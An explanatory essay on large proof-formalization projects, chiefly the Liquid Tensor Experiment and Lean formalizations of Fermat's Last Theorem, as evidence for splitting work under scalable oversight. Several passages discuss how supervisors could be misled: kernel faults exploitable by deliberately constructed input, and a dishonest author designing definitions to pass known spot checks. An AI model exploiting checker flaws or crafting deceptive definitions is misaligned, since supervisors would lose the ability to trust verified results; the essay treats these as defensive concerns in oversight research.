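# Large formalization projects as evidence on splitting work for scalable oversight

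## Splitting work so that it can be checked, and what a proof assistant adds

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that develops methods for supervising work the supervisor could not do, or fully check, unaided. Several of its proposals involve splitting a large task into pieces small enough to check, then trusting the whole because the pieces passed. Contributors to large formalization projects have tried this at full scale. In formalization, people write definitions, statements and proofs in a language that a computer can check. In the biggest projects, many contributors each supply a few pieces without seeing the rest.

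Long arguments were hard to check before AI. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of it runs to 129 pages. Wiles had presented an earlier version in June 1993. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the AI company Anthropic's account of its own later work on the theorem, several mathematicians had been checking that version intensively for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, first alone and then with a former student, Richard Taylor.

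Adding people does not remove the problem. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the Polymath Project, in which anyone could help solve a research problem in the comments of a blog. It produced theorems, but *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, by the journalist Kevin Hartnett, recounts that every extra participant raised the odds of a mistake and that the only safeguard was a moderator who read everything carefully. As the group grew, it could produce more mathematics without being able to check more.

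### Decomposition and factored cognition

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks whose results combine into a result for the whole. Suppose the treasurer of a large club must vouch for a year's accounts but has no time to go through them. Twelve volunteers each compare one month of receipts with the bank statement, which takes an evening and requires no knowledge of the other months. The treasurer then only has to add up the monthly totals and check that each of the first eleven closing balances matches the next month's opening balance. The treasurer's confidence still depends on facts that no volunteer could see from one month's papers, such as whether the club has a second bank account.

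Factored cognition is the proposal that hard thinking, too, can be split into many small subtasks, each solved with little context. Ought, the research organisation behind the term, illustrates it with a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. You have 15 minutes to answer a question and can use up to 100 fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. All 100 copies together add 25 hours of thinking. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the new layer adds 2,500 hours, though nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes. Ought left open which tasks could not be done this way. The French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of investing $100,000 to do the most social good, where it is easier to list the sub-questions than to know whether someone has answered them well. Factored cognition is attractive for oversight because a supervisor can follow the steps of reasoning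 even when they cannot judge the final answer. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer describes this as the difference between supervising processes and supervising outcomes. Amplification and debate turn the idea into formal schemes.

Neither idea guarantees that a piece is right. A volunteer can misread a receipt, and an assistant's answer can be plausible but wrong. A proof assistant can check each piece, but only for the narrow class of work that people can express as formal proof.

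Terence Tao, who had led some of the Polymath projects, tried the combination in November 2023 on a new result of his with Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. The plan had 13 sections, within which Tao split the argument into lemmas (small supporting results) of about five lines, where an ordinary paper might use twenty. Volunteers claimed lemmas in a chat thread, and software checked their submissions. The project took about three weeks. Tao's next one, according to Hartnett, divided a survey of algebraic laws into 22 million yes-or-no questions. Volunteers settled more than 99% within days, but six months after the start they were stuck on the last four. Pieces of the same form can differ greatly in difficulty, so the share finished is a poor measure of how much work remains.

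### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which people write formal proofs and a program checks them. The relevant ones here are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). A user writes definitions, such as what it means for a number to be even, uses them to write statements, and then proves those statements. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a platform where AI agents divide up formalization work, explains that in Lean a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore like checking that a spreadsheet formula returns a number rather than text. The check is mechanical and doesn't require understanding why the theorem is true.

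The kernel is the small program that accepts or rejects every proof. A proof assistant also includes a great deal of other software, such as tools that search for proofs and fill in routine steps. Users need not trust those tools, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof whatever produced it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out. The same holds for whoever wrote the proof, so a supervisor who relies on the kernel does not need to judge whether the author is reliable, whether that is a student, a Fields medallist or a language model.

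Using a proof assistant takes longer because more of the argument must be spelled out. When Tao formalized a ten-page paper in Lean as a first exercise, it took nearly a month instead of the week he had expected, partly because he had to justify facts as simple as three numbers above 1 adding up to at least 3.

Axioms are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes equivalent statements equal, another allows picking an element from any non-empty collection, and the third concerns treating related objects as the same. Users can add their own axioms, but Lean cannot check whether these are true. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual declares a false statement as an axiom and proves 2 = 5 from it. As a safeguard, the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a proof depends on, directly or through other theorems.

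A placeholder is a marked gap that lets others use a statement before anyone has proved it. In Lean the placeholder is the word `sorry`. It relies on a special axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything, so a finished proof must not depend on it. While the work is under way, placeholders make division of labour possible, because people can work on a proof before the results it uses have been proved.

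### A parent statement with two gaps

The following Lean code concerns the claim that n² + n is even for every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on). The plan is to treat even and odd n separately. Here `n % 2` is the remainder when n is divided by 2.

```lean
theorem even_case (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 0) : (n * n + n) % 2 = 0 := by
  sorry

theorem odd_case (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 1) : (n * n + n) % 2 = 0 := by
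  sorry

theorem parent (n : Nat) : (n * n + n) % 2 = 0 := by
  cases Nat.mod_two_eq_zero_or_one n with
  | inl h => exact even_case n h
  | inr h => exact odd_case n h
```

The proof of `parent` takes from Lean's library the fact that every remainder is 0 or 1, and hands each case to one of the children. In the editor, blue double check marks now appear beside `parent`. The Lean reference manual warns that these marks appear even when theorems further down still contain `sorry`. Write A and B for the two children and P for the parent. What the kernel has established is

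(A and B) ⟹ P.

It has not established A, B or P. Running `#print axioms parent` brings this out, because `sorryAx` turns up in the list.

Two people can now fill the gaps without speaking to each other. One writes n = 2k and finds n² + n = 2(2k² + k). The other writes n = 2k + 1 and finds n² + n = 2(2k + 1)(k + 1). Once both have replaced `sorry` with a proof along these lines, `sorryAx` disappears from the list and P is a theorem, with no change to the parent's three lines.

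The plan itself can be bad. Suppose `odd_case` had stated that n² + n is divisible by 4. The parent would still follow with one more step, since multiples of 4 are even, and the check marks would still appear. But the child is now false (n = 1 gives 2), and anyone who tries to prove it will waste their time until somebody notices. Chen and colleagues report a real instance from their platform. An agent had rested its argument on an unproved lemma, and a second agent proved that the lemma was false. The first agent came back with a version that included the missing boundary condition, and that version held. Pechersky and Rute (2022) give the extreme case in the Lean community's chat, where Lean accepts a proof that 3 = 4 from a placeholder for 1 = 2, with the gap visible in the axiom list.

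### Three questions about a verified result

The word "verified" covers three separate questions: whether each piece is proved, whether the pieces fit together, and whether the top statement means what people wanted. In the treasurer's case, the questions are whether each month's receipts match the bank statement, whether each month's opening balance matches the previous month's closing balance, and whether the accounts cover all of the club's money.

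With a proof assistant, the kernel and the list of axioms settle the first question. They also settle the second, because the step that combines the pieces is itself a proof. When people divide work informally, two of them can use a word in slightly different senses and never find out. In Lean, the parent can use only the child's exact statement. If `odd_case` had covered only odd numbers above 10, the last line of `parent` would have failed at once.

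People still have to answer the third question. If somebody wanted the result for all whole numbers, including negative ones, the code above would not cover −3, and no check would flag this. Assumptions can also be hidden inside a statement. In the exchange between Pechersky and Rute, a theorem that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes that 3 = 4 has a complete proof and an empty axiom list, and only someone who reads the statement will see that it is worthless. Such mismatches are common when AI writes the statements. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements examined were judged faithful to the meaning of the informal originals.

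People need to read only the top statement and the definitions it uses. They can skip the intermediate statements, because a misdescribed lemma either helps to prove the top statement or is useless. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a project in which people wrote the statement of the goal and AI agents wrote, checked and proved everything else, 29,511 theorems in all. Fermat's Last Theorem is a favourable case because it can be stated in one line. For an operating system or a compiler, the top statement is a specification, a formal account of what the program is supposed to do, and it can be long enough to contain mistakes of its own.

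The answers to the first two questions are only as reliable as the checker. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain bugs, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and the tool checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and, on the strictest setting, is accepted by several independently written kernels. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog, that he compiled Anthropic's 13.4 million lines, ran comparator on them, and found that they passed.

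Kernels do have faults. The July release notes of Lean (2026) describe one that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement, even under comparator. The September notes of Lean (2026) list three more faults that allowed a false proof, which an OpenAI researcher found using the company's internal models. The developers fixed all four. The September faults needed deliberately constructed input, so they posed little risk to a project of well-meaning volunteers. They are more worrying for a supervisor of capable AI systems, because those systems may be good at finding such input.

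### The main projects

Four of the efforts below concern theorems and two concern software.

| Project and goal | Years | Who worked | Proof assistant | How they cut the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Tensor Experiment: a theorem by Peter Scholze | About 18 months, to July 2022 | Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and volunteers | Lean | A blueprint: a readable plan of the proof with a graph of which statements depend on which |
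| Fermat's Last Theorem, human-led | Since 2024 | Kevin Buzzard and volunteers | Lean | A blueprint, aiming first to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, by AI | 11 days in August 2026 | Dozens of Claude agents, with occasional human direction | Lean | Agents split statements into smaller ones in a shared graph |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, AI rerun | 28.7 hours, reported November 2026 | 1,000 Claude agents | Lean | A list of 60 statements, with one lead agent and 999 helpers |
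| seL4: an operating system kernel | First full proof in 2009, extended since | Researchers at NICTA, Australia | Isabelle | Layers of description, from specification down to C code |
| CompCert: a C compiler | Since 2005 | Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, France | Rocq | One proof for each pass of the compiler |

The projects had different motives. Scholze wanted to convince himself that his own proof was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem. His project, which has £1 million in funding over five years, also aims to add modern number theory to Lean's library and to give people a document through which they can explore the proof. Lean's developers stress that contributors need not be expert in the whole argument. The rerun was a test of coordination. Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling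 multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the agents started with 47 lemmas already proved in the August run.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most evidence about these projects comes from case reports, often written by participants. A case report can show that a way of splitting the work is feasible and where it failed, but it is poor at explaining why. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the projects completed on their platform, where stronger models and better coordination tools arrived together. Separating their effects would require holding the model fixed and varying only the tools. A project's fame can also confound its results. After Tao's three-week project, Commelin pointed out that it had attracted so much help because of its high profile.

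Fault-finding studies try to break software that already has a proof. Each bug they find reveals something the proof did not cover or an assumption that failed. If they find none, the value of that result depends on how hard they looked. Measurements such as person-years or lines of proof can show how effort grows with project size and whether anyone predicted that growth, though a pattern among finished projects may not hold for abandoned ones.

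Experiments that split tasks without a proof checker come closest to everyday oversight of AI, since most work cannot be checked by a proof assistant. Researchers can also use them to compare conditions and so isolate a cause, though usually on problems far smaller than formalizing a theorem or verifying a compiler. A theoretical proof that an oversight scheme works holds wherever its assumptions do, but it is an open question whether real supervisors and AI systems satisfy those assumptions.

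## The Liquid Tensor Experiment: a proof split by a written plan

On 5 December 2020 Peter Scholze, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, publicly challenged others to check one of his theorems on a computer. He was 99.9% sure it was true but did not think that was enough for a result this important. He had found the proof in July 2019. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), he worked it out in his head between a Monday and a Friday and wrote almost nothing down. He finished before the weekend because he doubted he could rebuild the argument in his mind after a break.

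Johan Commelin, who led the formalization from the University of Freiburg, quotes Scholze's reasons in the slides of a 2023 talk, *Liquid Tensor Experiment*. Scholze thought that nobody else had dared to go through the details, and the study groups he knew of had all stopped before reaching this proof. He also distrusted his own persuasiveness. He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and some top mathematicians had once accepted a proof of his with a fatal mistake. He expected other people to use the theorem as a black box, so an error in its proof might never be found.

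### What the theorem says

Scholze and Dustin Clausen want to replace topological spaces, the standard setting for ideas such as continuity, with condensed sets, which work better with algebra. The approach had succeeded for some number systems, but the real numbers were harder. The theorem is the technical core of the claim that the approach also works for the real numbers.

It involves two objects. V is a p-Banach space, a kind of vector space with a notion of length. M is a space of measures, which assign numbers to the parts of a set S that is a limit of finite sets, as the set of all infinite strings of decimal digits is. Under certain conditions on the numbers that define V and M, the theorem states that

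Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

Roughly, Ext¹(A, B) lists the ways to build a larger group that contains B and becomes A once B is divided out. If A and B each have two elements, there are two ways: one puts the groups side by side, and the other gives the group of hours on a four-hour clock. When Ext¹ is zero, side by side is the only option. The theorem therefore rules out any other way of combining M and V, and it shows that the corresponding higher groups are zero too.

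### Starting with the doubtful part

Scholze told the volunteers that the part he was unsure about was Theorem 9.4, an intermediate result in his lecture notes, so Commelin made it the first target. The project's front page, the Lean community's *lean liquid*, describes the two resulting subprojects, which were to prove Theorem 9.4 and to prove that it implies the main theorem. Either could be finished without the other, but starting with the first made sense because work on the second would have been wasted if Theorem 9.4 had turned out to be false.

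Theorem 9.4, which looks nothing like the main theorem, concerns sequences of groups linked by maps, in which every element has a size. For each number m, it provides constants that control how fast sizes can grow over the first m steps, and the same constants have to work for every finite set S and every suitable V. A proof like this can fail if one estimate needs a larger constant than expected, since later estimates depend on it. Scholze told Quanta that when he shifted one parameter, it was hard to know how far the other parts moved.

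Commelin worked alone for about a month to formalize the statement, then opened the project to the public. Adam Topaz, of the University of Alberta, led the project with him. Commelin estimates that about 15 people contributed. Topaz (2024), in *What formalized mathematics is all about?*, counts about 12 main contributors and 30 in total.

Commelin handed out the work in the Lean community's online chat. In a March thread, *possible targets for this week* (2021), he hoped to finish two lemmas within days, pointed to the placeholders still open in each, and warned that a "monster proof" would remain. People picked the parts that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, saw a request for Gordan's lemma, a known result close to his field, and spent a week on it. Commelin completed the proof of Theorem 9.4 on 29 May 2021, less than six months after the challenge. The second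 subproject took until 14 July 2022.

Commelin stresses in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, the slides of a talk from September 2022, that most contributors did not need to understand the whole proof. But some people did follow all of it, including Scholze, who answered questions in the chat throughout, and Commelin, who kept track of how the parts fitted together. Commelin had failed to understand the proof on paper and came to understand it only by formalizing it. When Scholze wrote about the first milestone on 5 June 2021, he guessed that, besides its authors, the computer and Commelin now understood the proof. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can contribute without much context, but weaker evidence that a project can do without anyone who has it.

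### The blueprint

Commelin and Patrick Massot, who wrote the blueprint software, edited and expanded Scholze's lecture notes into the project's written plan, *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment*. Each item in the plan links to the matching Lean code. Mathematicians with no training in Lean could read and improve the plan, while people who knew Lean could use its dependency graph to see where work was needed.

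Topaz reports that by 2024 blueprints had become more or less standard for large Lean projects. A typical graph uses colours to show which lemmas are proved, which are ready to prove, and which still lack a prerequisite, so contributors can see what they can work on next.

The plan is not formally proved, so it can be wrong. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) describes a project on the mathematics of random motion. The team added a lemma after finding a small gap in the blueprint's argument, and corrected several constants. They had written out the most technical proof in detail and left out many standard ones. Deciding how finely to split a plan therefore means judging where people will get stuck.

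A blueprint also requires someone to know in advance how the proof will go. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that participants in Terence Tao's survey of algebraic laws could not organise the work around a blueprint prepared beforehand, because they did not yet know which of their 22 million statements were true. They made progress when someone found an idea that let automated provers settle one or more pairs of laws. Blueprints were still useful for individual hard cases, where participants developed the plan and the proof together. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Scholze had already done the hardest part of the decomposition when he wrote his proof as a series of lemmas.

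People also have to keep the readable document and the Lean code consistent, because the same information usually appears in both. *LeanArchitect* (2026) presents a tool that generates the blueprint from notes attached to the code and works out the dependencies automatically.

### Agreeing on an object before building it

A blueprint divides proofs, but the group also had to divide the construction of complicated objects that many lemmas would depend on. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) describes how they did this with abstraction boundaries, which separate what an object does from how someone built it. Once the group had agreed on what an object should do, people could work on lemmas that used it before anyone had built it.

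Their method starts with a target, such as a definition or a theorem. The team writes down what the target must satisfy, which Commelin and Topaz call its specification. The team then breaks both into simpler parts and treats each part as a new target. At every stage, placeholders stand in for missing work. Lean accepts placeholders for objects as well as proofs, so people can prove things about an object before anyone has constructed it.

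One of their examples concerns condensed abelian groups, the objects in which the main theorem lives. The team needed to know that these form an abelian category, a setting in which the usual tools of algebra work. They began with a single line:

```lean
instance : abelian (Condensed Ab) := sorry
```

From then on, everyone could use those tools. Some contributors might also need to know that maps between these groups add in the obvious way. This would be true of the intended construction, but that didn't exist yet, so the fact was added as a second statement with its own placeholder. The next step was to replace the line above with several smaller gaps, including one for the rule for adding maps. A contributor could then choose that rule so that the second statement held by definition, closing both gaps at once.

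Commelin and Topaz call each placeholder a unit of mathematical debt. Placeholders enforce some discipline, because nobody can rely on the details of a construction that does not exist. Lean imposes a similar discipline on finished proofs, because other parts of the project can use only the statements they prove. In ordinary papers, mathematicians often write that a result follows "by the proof of" some lemma, because the proof established more than the lemma stated. A reader then has to read the earlier proof to check the later one. In Lean, whoever needs the stronger fact must state it separately.

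The boundaries also limited how much work had to be redone when plans changed. The team had a working definition of Ext for single objects and later found that they needed it for whole sequences of objects. Replacing the definition broke the proofs that depended on how the old one worked, and Lean flagged each of them. Proofs that used only the agreed properties should not need changes in such a case. Commelin says that changing a specification takes little work compared with changing a full library. He adds that the group sometimes had to rework large proofs or libraries anyway, and that it was painful.

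### What had to change along the way

The volunteers found no serious error in Scholze's proof, which he described as correct "up to some usual slight imprecisions". Two of these had worried him. One involved quotient norms, which measure size after one group has been divided by another. The size of a class is the greatest lower bound of the sizes of its members, and there may be no member of exactly that size, so an argument that picks such a member needs repair. Scholze admitted to sweating a little that day, but the fix required only minor changes. The other was in the third hypothesis of Lemma 9.6, and he corrected it quickly too. He said that both were the kind of oversight he had feared. The project shows that line-by-line formalization finds small slips that an expert author missed. It doesn't show how well the method works on a badly wrong proof, because this proof had no serious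 error.

Other problems arose from how the team had divided the work. In March 2021 Commelin reported in a thread called *9.5 => 9.4 pain* (2021) that a placeholder in the project's main file was probably impossible to fill. It stood for the step deriving Theorem 9.4 from a closely related result. The team had specified one ingredient only by how it relates to other objects. This allowed sizes to change by a bounded factor, but the step needed them to stay exactly the same. Everything built on the specification had still passed the kernel. The group completed Theorem 9.4 eleven weeks later, so the problem was in the set-up rather than the mathematics.

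Mistakes of this kind could surface very late. On 11 July 2022, three days before the project ended, Topaz (2022), in *Q' SES*, told the group that a file lacked a necessary assumption that certain constants eventually exceed any given bound. He warned that adding it might break things elsewhere. A proof assistant has a clear advantage over a shared document here because it identifies every place where the new assumption is missing.

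The largest change to the plan, a switch from Breen–Deligne resolutions to MacLane's Q′ construction, was an improvement. Scholze's route to the main theorem used the resolutions, which replace a group with a sequence of simpler ones, but the proof that they exist draws on homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, the Lean community's progress report from between the two milestones, describes how the group identified the two properties of the resolutions that mattered most. The construction must apply uniformly to all groups, and applying it to two groups side by side must give, in a suitable sense, the same result as applying it to each separately. The Q′ construction has both properties and was much easier to formalize.

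After the substitution, the group could no longer use another helpful property of Breen–Deligne resolutions, so they needed a new lemma: if every Ext group from Q′(A) to B is zero, then so is every Ext group from A to B. They knew of no published proof. But writing down what a component had to do had led them to a simpler one, which they might not have looked for if they had translated the paper line by line.

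### Ten lines that took a year

Kevin Buzzard, who also took part, compared the two halves in a chat thread started by the mathematician Johannes Schmitt, *AI-discovered proof on psi-integrals* (2025). In Scholze's notes, the proof of the concrete statement takes about eight pages, and formalizing it took six months. The argument that reduces the main theorem to the concrete statement takes fewer than ten lines, but formalizing it took over a year.

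The ten lines are short because an expert reader already knows the theory behind them. The concrete statement involves objects that undergraduates meet, and much of the supporting material was available in mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The main theorem is about Ext groups of condensed abelian groups. The volunteers had to develop a general theory of Ext and show that it applied to these groups just to state the theorem without placeholders. They then needed results about long sequences of groups, which different people took on, and separate work linking the measures in the main theorem to the objects in Theorem 9.4.

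The length of a piece on paper was therefore a very bad guide to the work it would take, and the number of placeholders would have been little better. Commelin and Topaz later suggested giving each placeholder a weight as a rough measure of its difficulty, so that a project could track the total weight remaining.

Ben Toner counted 90,967 lines of code in the finished project, with 3,400 lemmas, 136 theorems and 2,360 definitions. He posted the count in the *blogpost* thread (2022), where Commelin drafted the announcement. Much of the code was general mathematics that others could reuse, but only after more work. A year later, *Towards solid abelian groups* (2023) still urged moving as much of it as possible into mathlib.

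Whether the second half was worth doing depends on what someone wants from a proof. Schmitt faced a similar choice with a result whose proof came from GPT-5. He had AI tools formalize two and a half pages of error-prone inequalities and left one page of geometry to human readers, because Lean's library lacked the necessary theory. He estimated that this gave about half the benefit of formalizing everything for 0.01% of the work. The figures are a guess, but the same reasoning supports Commelin's decision to begin with Theorem 9.4.

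### Trusting more than a thousand definitions

Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, the liquid theorem has a statement that is itself hard to check. The statement fits on a few lines of Lean, but Commelin counts more than 1,000 definitions that it depends on, and he thinks checking them all by hand is unrealistic. Commelin and Topaz put the number at several thousand, most of them from mathlib.

After finishing, the team joked that they might have accidentally defined Ext to be zero, which would have made the theorem true but worthless. To show that they had not, they added a folder of examples in which Lean proves that each main object behaves as mathematicians expect. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains the files to readers with little Lean experience.

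| Object | What the examples prove about the formal definition |
|---|---|
| Real numbers | They form a complete ordered field, and every other such field matches them in exactly one way |
| Condensed abelian groups | They satisfy the textbook condition, written out in full |
| Spaces of measures | They agree with a standard description in terms of continuous functions |
| p-Banach spaces | Lengths scale as they should, and a familiar space of infinite sequences is an example |
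| Ext | Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is ℤ/n, and Ext has the universal property that characterises it |

Here ℤ/n is the group of hours on an n-hour clock, so for n = 2 the calculation recovers the two ways of combining two-element groups. This result rules out a definition under which Ext is always zero.

Commelin and Topaz compare the method to the duck test, by which something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. Some of the examples provide stronger evidence. Only one complete ordered field exists, up to relabelling, so the first row rules out a wrong definition of the real numbers. The universal property does the same for Ext. A single calculation or a single example of a p-Banach space is only a spot check, which a faulty definition could pass.

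This difference matters if the author of the definitions might be dishonest. Commelin and Topaz point out that "evil" contributors could have made Ext zero. They consider even innocent mistakes like this rare, because an honest mathematician writes a proof with the intended objects in mind. A supervisor of an AI system may not be able to assume honesty. A dishonest author who knows the spot checks in advance could design a definition to pass them, whereas a proof that only one object fits the description would hold no matter who wrote it. However, the terms in the description must also be defined correctly. To state the universal property of Ext, the team relied on another notion that they had defined themselves because it was not in mathlib. The examples greatly reduce how much a sceptic must read, but they don't eliminate the need to read some of it.

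The folder also left one known difference in place. To avoid paradoxes, Clausen and Scholze limit the size of the sets they use. The Lean version handles size differently, which brings it closer to a neighbouring theory by Clark Barwick and Peter Haine. The Lean community discloses this in its explanation. Experts may regard the difference as harmless, but people, not the kernel, found it and decided it was acceptable.

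Later software can narrow down which definitions people need to read. *Lean Atlas* (2026) includes a tool that starts from a chosen theorem and picks out the parts of a project whose meaning could affect it. The tool treats mathlib as trusted, so it would leave out most of the definitions that Commelin and Topaz counted.

Scholze's confidence "radically changed" because he watched the volunteers follow his manuscript line by line during the first half and catch small slips. By June 2021 he had no doubts about the main proof. He said the second half added nothing to his confidence, though he joked that it had already been at 100%. He did not base his confidence on the definitions. After the project ended he said that checking them was "unfeasible", and that people find it easier to convince themselves that a proof contains enough ideas than to be certain that every definition is right.

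He could stop there because he had written the ten-line reduction and knew it was sound. In June 2021, an outsider had to trust that the verified statement was connected to the original claim, because the statement was so technical that only a specialist could check the connection. The extra year of work removed the need for that trust, but the outsider then had to accept a much larger set of definitions, which is why the team wrote the examples.

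## The human-led formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem

The Liquid Tensor volunteers eventually formalized everything their theorem needed. Kevin Buzzard, one of those volunteers, planned to leave most of the mathematics out of his own project, at least at first. He wants Lean to check that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from results that mathematicians already accepted in the 1980s.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, is paying for the work from October 2024 to September 2029. According to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the project's front page, Wiles's collaborator Richard Taylor planned almost all of the route in discussions with Buzzard. The route is a 21st-century version of the original proof, with improvements that several number theorists have made since.

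### Stopping at 1989

The project stops where it does mainly because the full proof is so long. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) puts the two papers that completed the proof at about 150 pages, but the whole argument at 2,000 to 3,000 pages once everything they rely on is written out. When he applied for the grant in 2023, a typical formalization project covered a few hundred pages at most and had several authors.

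*Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the project's written plan, lets contributors assume major theorems published by 31 December 1989. The proof begins by using a supposed counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem to build an elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) called the Frey curve. A theorem that Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s, which the project assumes, implies that this curve has a certain property. Wiles's theorem, which the project has to prove, implies that it does not, so no counterexample can exist.

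At the end of the first phase, the kernel will therefore have established only that the assumed results imply Fermat's Last Theorem. Confidence in Mazur's theorem will still come from the experts who have studied the proof and used the result for almost fifty years. Choosing which results to assume means choosing where to rely on other mathematicians instead of the kernel. Somebody also has to check that each assumed statement matches what its author proved, since a contributor could accidentally write a stronger statement that is false.

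The cut-off also saves the project from defining many difficult objects. In April 2026 mathlib already had every definition needed to state Mazur's theorem, but Mazur's 150-page proof uses objects that mathlib lacked. Buzzard points out that several of the hardest missing definitions are used almost entirely to prove theorems from before 1990. Assuming a result saves the most work when its statement is easy to write in Lean but its proof is hard to formalize.

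### From a blueprint chapter to mathlib

On 1 October 2024, Buzzard began working almost entirely on the formalization. That day, he invited others to work on a chapter of the blueprint in *Outstanding Tasks, V5*, a thread in the Lean community's chat (Buzzard, 2024). The chapter concerned a general theorem of algebra that implies the existence of Frobenius elements, symmetries that number theorists use to study primes. He split the work into seven tasks on GitHub, which hosts the project's code, and asked people to claim a task before starting it.

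The fourth task was to prove a lemma that, under suitable conditions, every nonzero element of a number system divides some nonzero element of a smaller system inside it. For example, 2 + i divides 5, because (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5. Buzzard thought the lemma might already be in mathlib but could not find it. Daniel Morrison submitted a proof two days later.

Alex Brodbelt, who was still learning Lean, claimed the fifth task, which used that lemma, but could not apply it in Lean. Andrew Yang, one of Buzzard's PhD students, suggested that the statement covered too narrow a class of objects. Morrison added that he had reworded part of the statement when he proved the lemma, because the original form was awkward to use. A correct lemma can still be hard for the next person to use if its statement doesn't suit the place where they need it.

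Meanwhile Thomas Browning, who needed the main theorem for a different project, had found a more direct proof that avoided some of the planned steps. He announced it on 14 October, filled the last gap that day and began preparing the result for review at mathlib. Yang told Brodbelt that Browning's version probably covered his task, but that the task was still worth doing as practice. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* lists the chapter as the first success among its "mini-projects", which are small, mostly independent pieces of work. Because the seven tasks had committed everyone working on them to one proof, the people filling in its steps had little reason to look for a better one, whereas Browning was working on the theorem as a whole.

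Contributions to the project's own code go through a fixed procedure, which Monticone (2024), in *Project Dashboard*, set out the same month:

1. A contributor comments "claim" on an open task. Each person can hold only one task at a time.
2. They write the proof and propose it as a change to the project's code.
3. They mark the change as ready for review.
4. A maintainer approves it, asks for changes or gives other feedback.

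Since the kernel checks the proofs, reviewers can concentrate on whether a definition is right and whether other people can use the result. The procedure took three weeks to set up, largely because Imperial was slow to grant permissions. It broke down in January 2025 because Buzzard had ignored an email telling him that an access token had expired.

### Waiting for the plan

Volunteers had finished or claimed all seven tasks within five days, but the next chapter was not ready. Buzzard was struggling to find time to write it. When Morrison offered to help with the typing, another contributor replied that the real job was to explain the mathematics simply enough for others to translate into Lean. Buzzard agreed and said he was having to write everything "on the fly".

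In the same thread, Floris van Doorn described how another team had dealt with this problem while formalizing a generalization of Carleson's theorem, which concerns when a function equals the sum of its Fourier series. The team first tried to work directly from the 37-page written proof. They once spent an hour on one sentence because van Doorn had to keep asking what to do next. The experts in the group then spent several months expanding the argument, and the team announced the project to volunteers only once it had a plan of about 150 pages. People who already understood the proof therefore did most of the work of splitting it.

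Terence Tao suggested that Buzzard hand over a whole sub-project, including its plan and direction, to a group of volunteers. This would ease the bottleneck only where volunteers know enough to write the plan. The mini-projects are typically at the level of an early graduate student. Buzzard expects that contributors to the modern part of the proof will need to be at least PhD students in number theory.

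He also keeps his master's and PhD students' projects out of the public blueprint. If the projects were listed there, other people could contribute to them, and examiners would find it harder to tell what each student had done. Leaving them out makes the blueprint a less complete record of who is working on what.

Review takes up experts' time too. Tao's survey of algebraic laws received about 450 proposed changes in three weeks. Shreyas Srinivas, who reviewed submissions with Tao and Pietro Monticone, thought the reviewers could have used more help. In February 2025 Monticone announced that a proof by the volunteer Django Peeters was ready to merge into the Fermat project, and Buzzard replied that he would review it first.

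### Definitions before theorems

Peeters had proved a statement that was in the blueprint but not on the task list. Buzzard had never turned that part into tasks because he was still experimenting with a definition of the adeles, a number system that combines the real numbers with another system for each prime. His definition was easier to work with than the textbook one, and he had proved on paper that the two agree for the part of the adeles that excludes the real numbers. Other parts of the blueprint were even less settled. In 2025 its introduction stated that the blueprint did not yet contain even a sketch of the full proof and asked readers to disregard its "disorganised ideas".

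Definitions are hard to divide among contributors because later work depends on them. Buzzard spent most of 2025 with several collaborators defining a space of automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions that are central to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and showing that the space is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so he could have assumed it, but he chose to prove it because he wanted the objects involved to end up in mathlib. *A bottom-up approach to formalisation in the FLT project* (Mercuri, 2026) reports that the proof of finite-dimensionality is complete and that the team is still moving results into mathlib.

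Writing for a library also changes how people state theorems. In a chat thread called *Hardly ramified representations*, Buzzard (2025) contrasts "the correct statement" with "a statement which suffices". Taylor had proved a result for one kind of number system, and Buzzard asked whether it also held for a broader class. The narrower version would have been enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, but a more general one would be more useful to other people.

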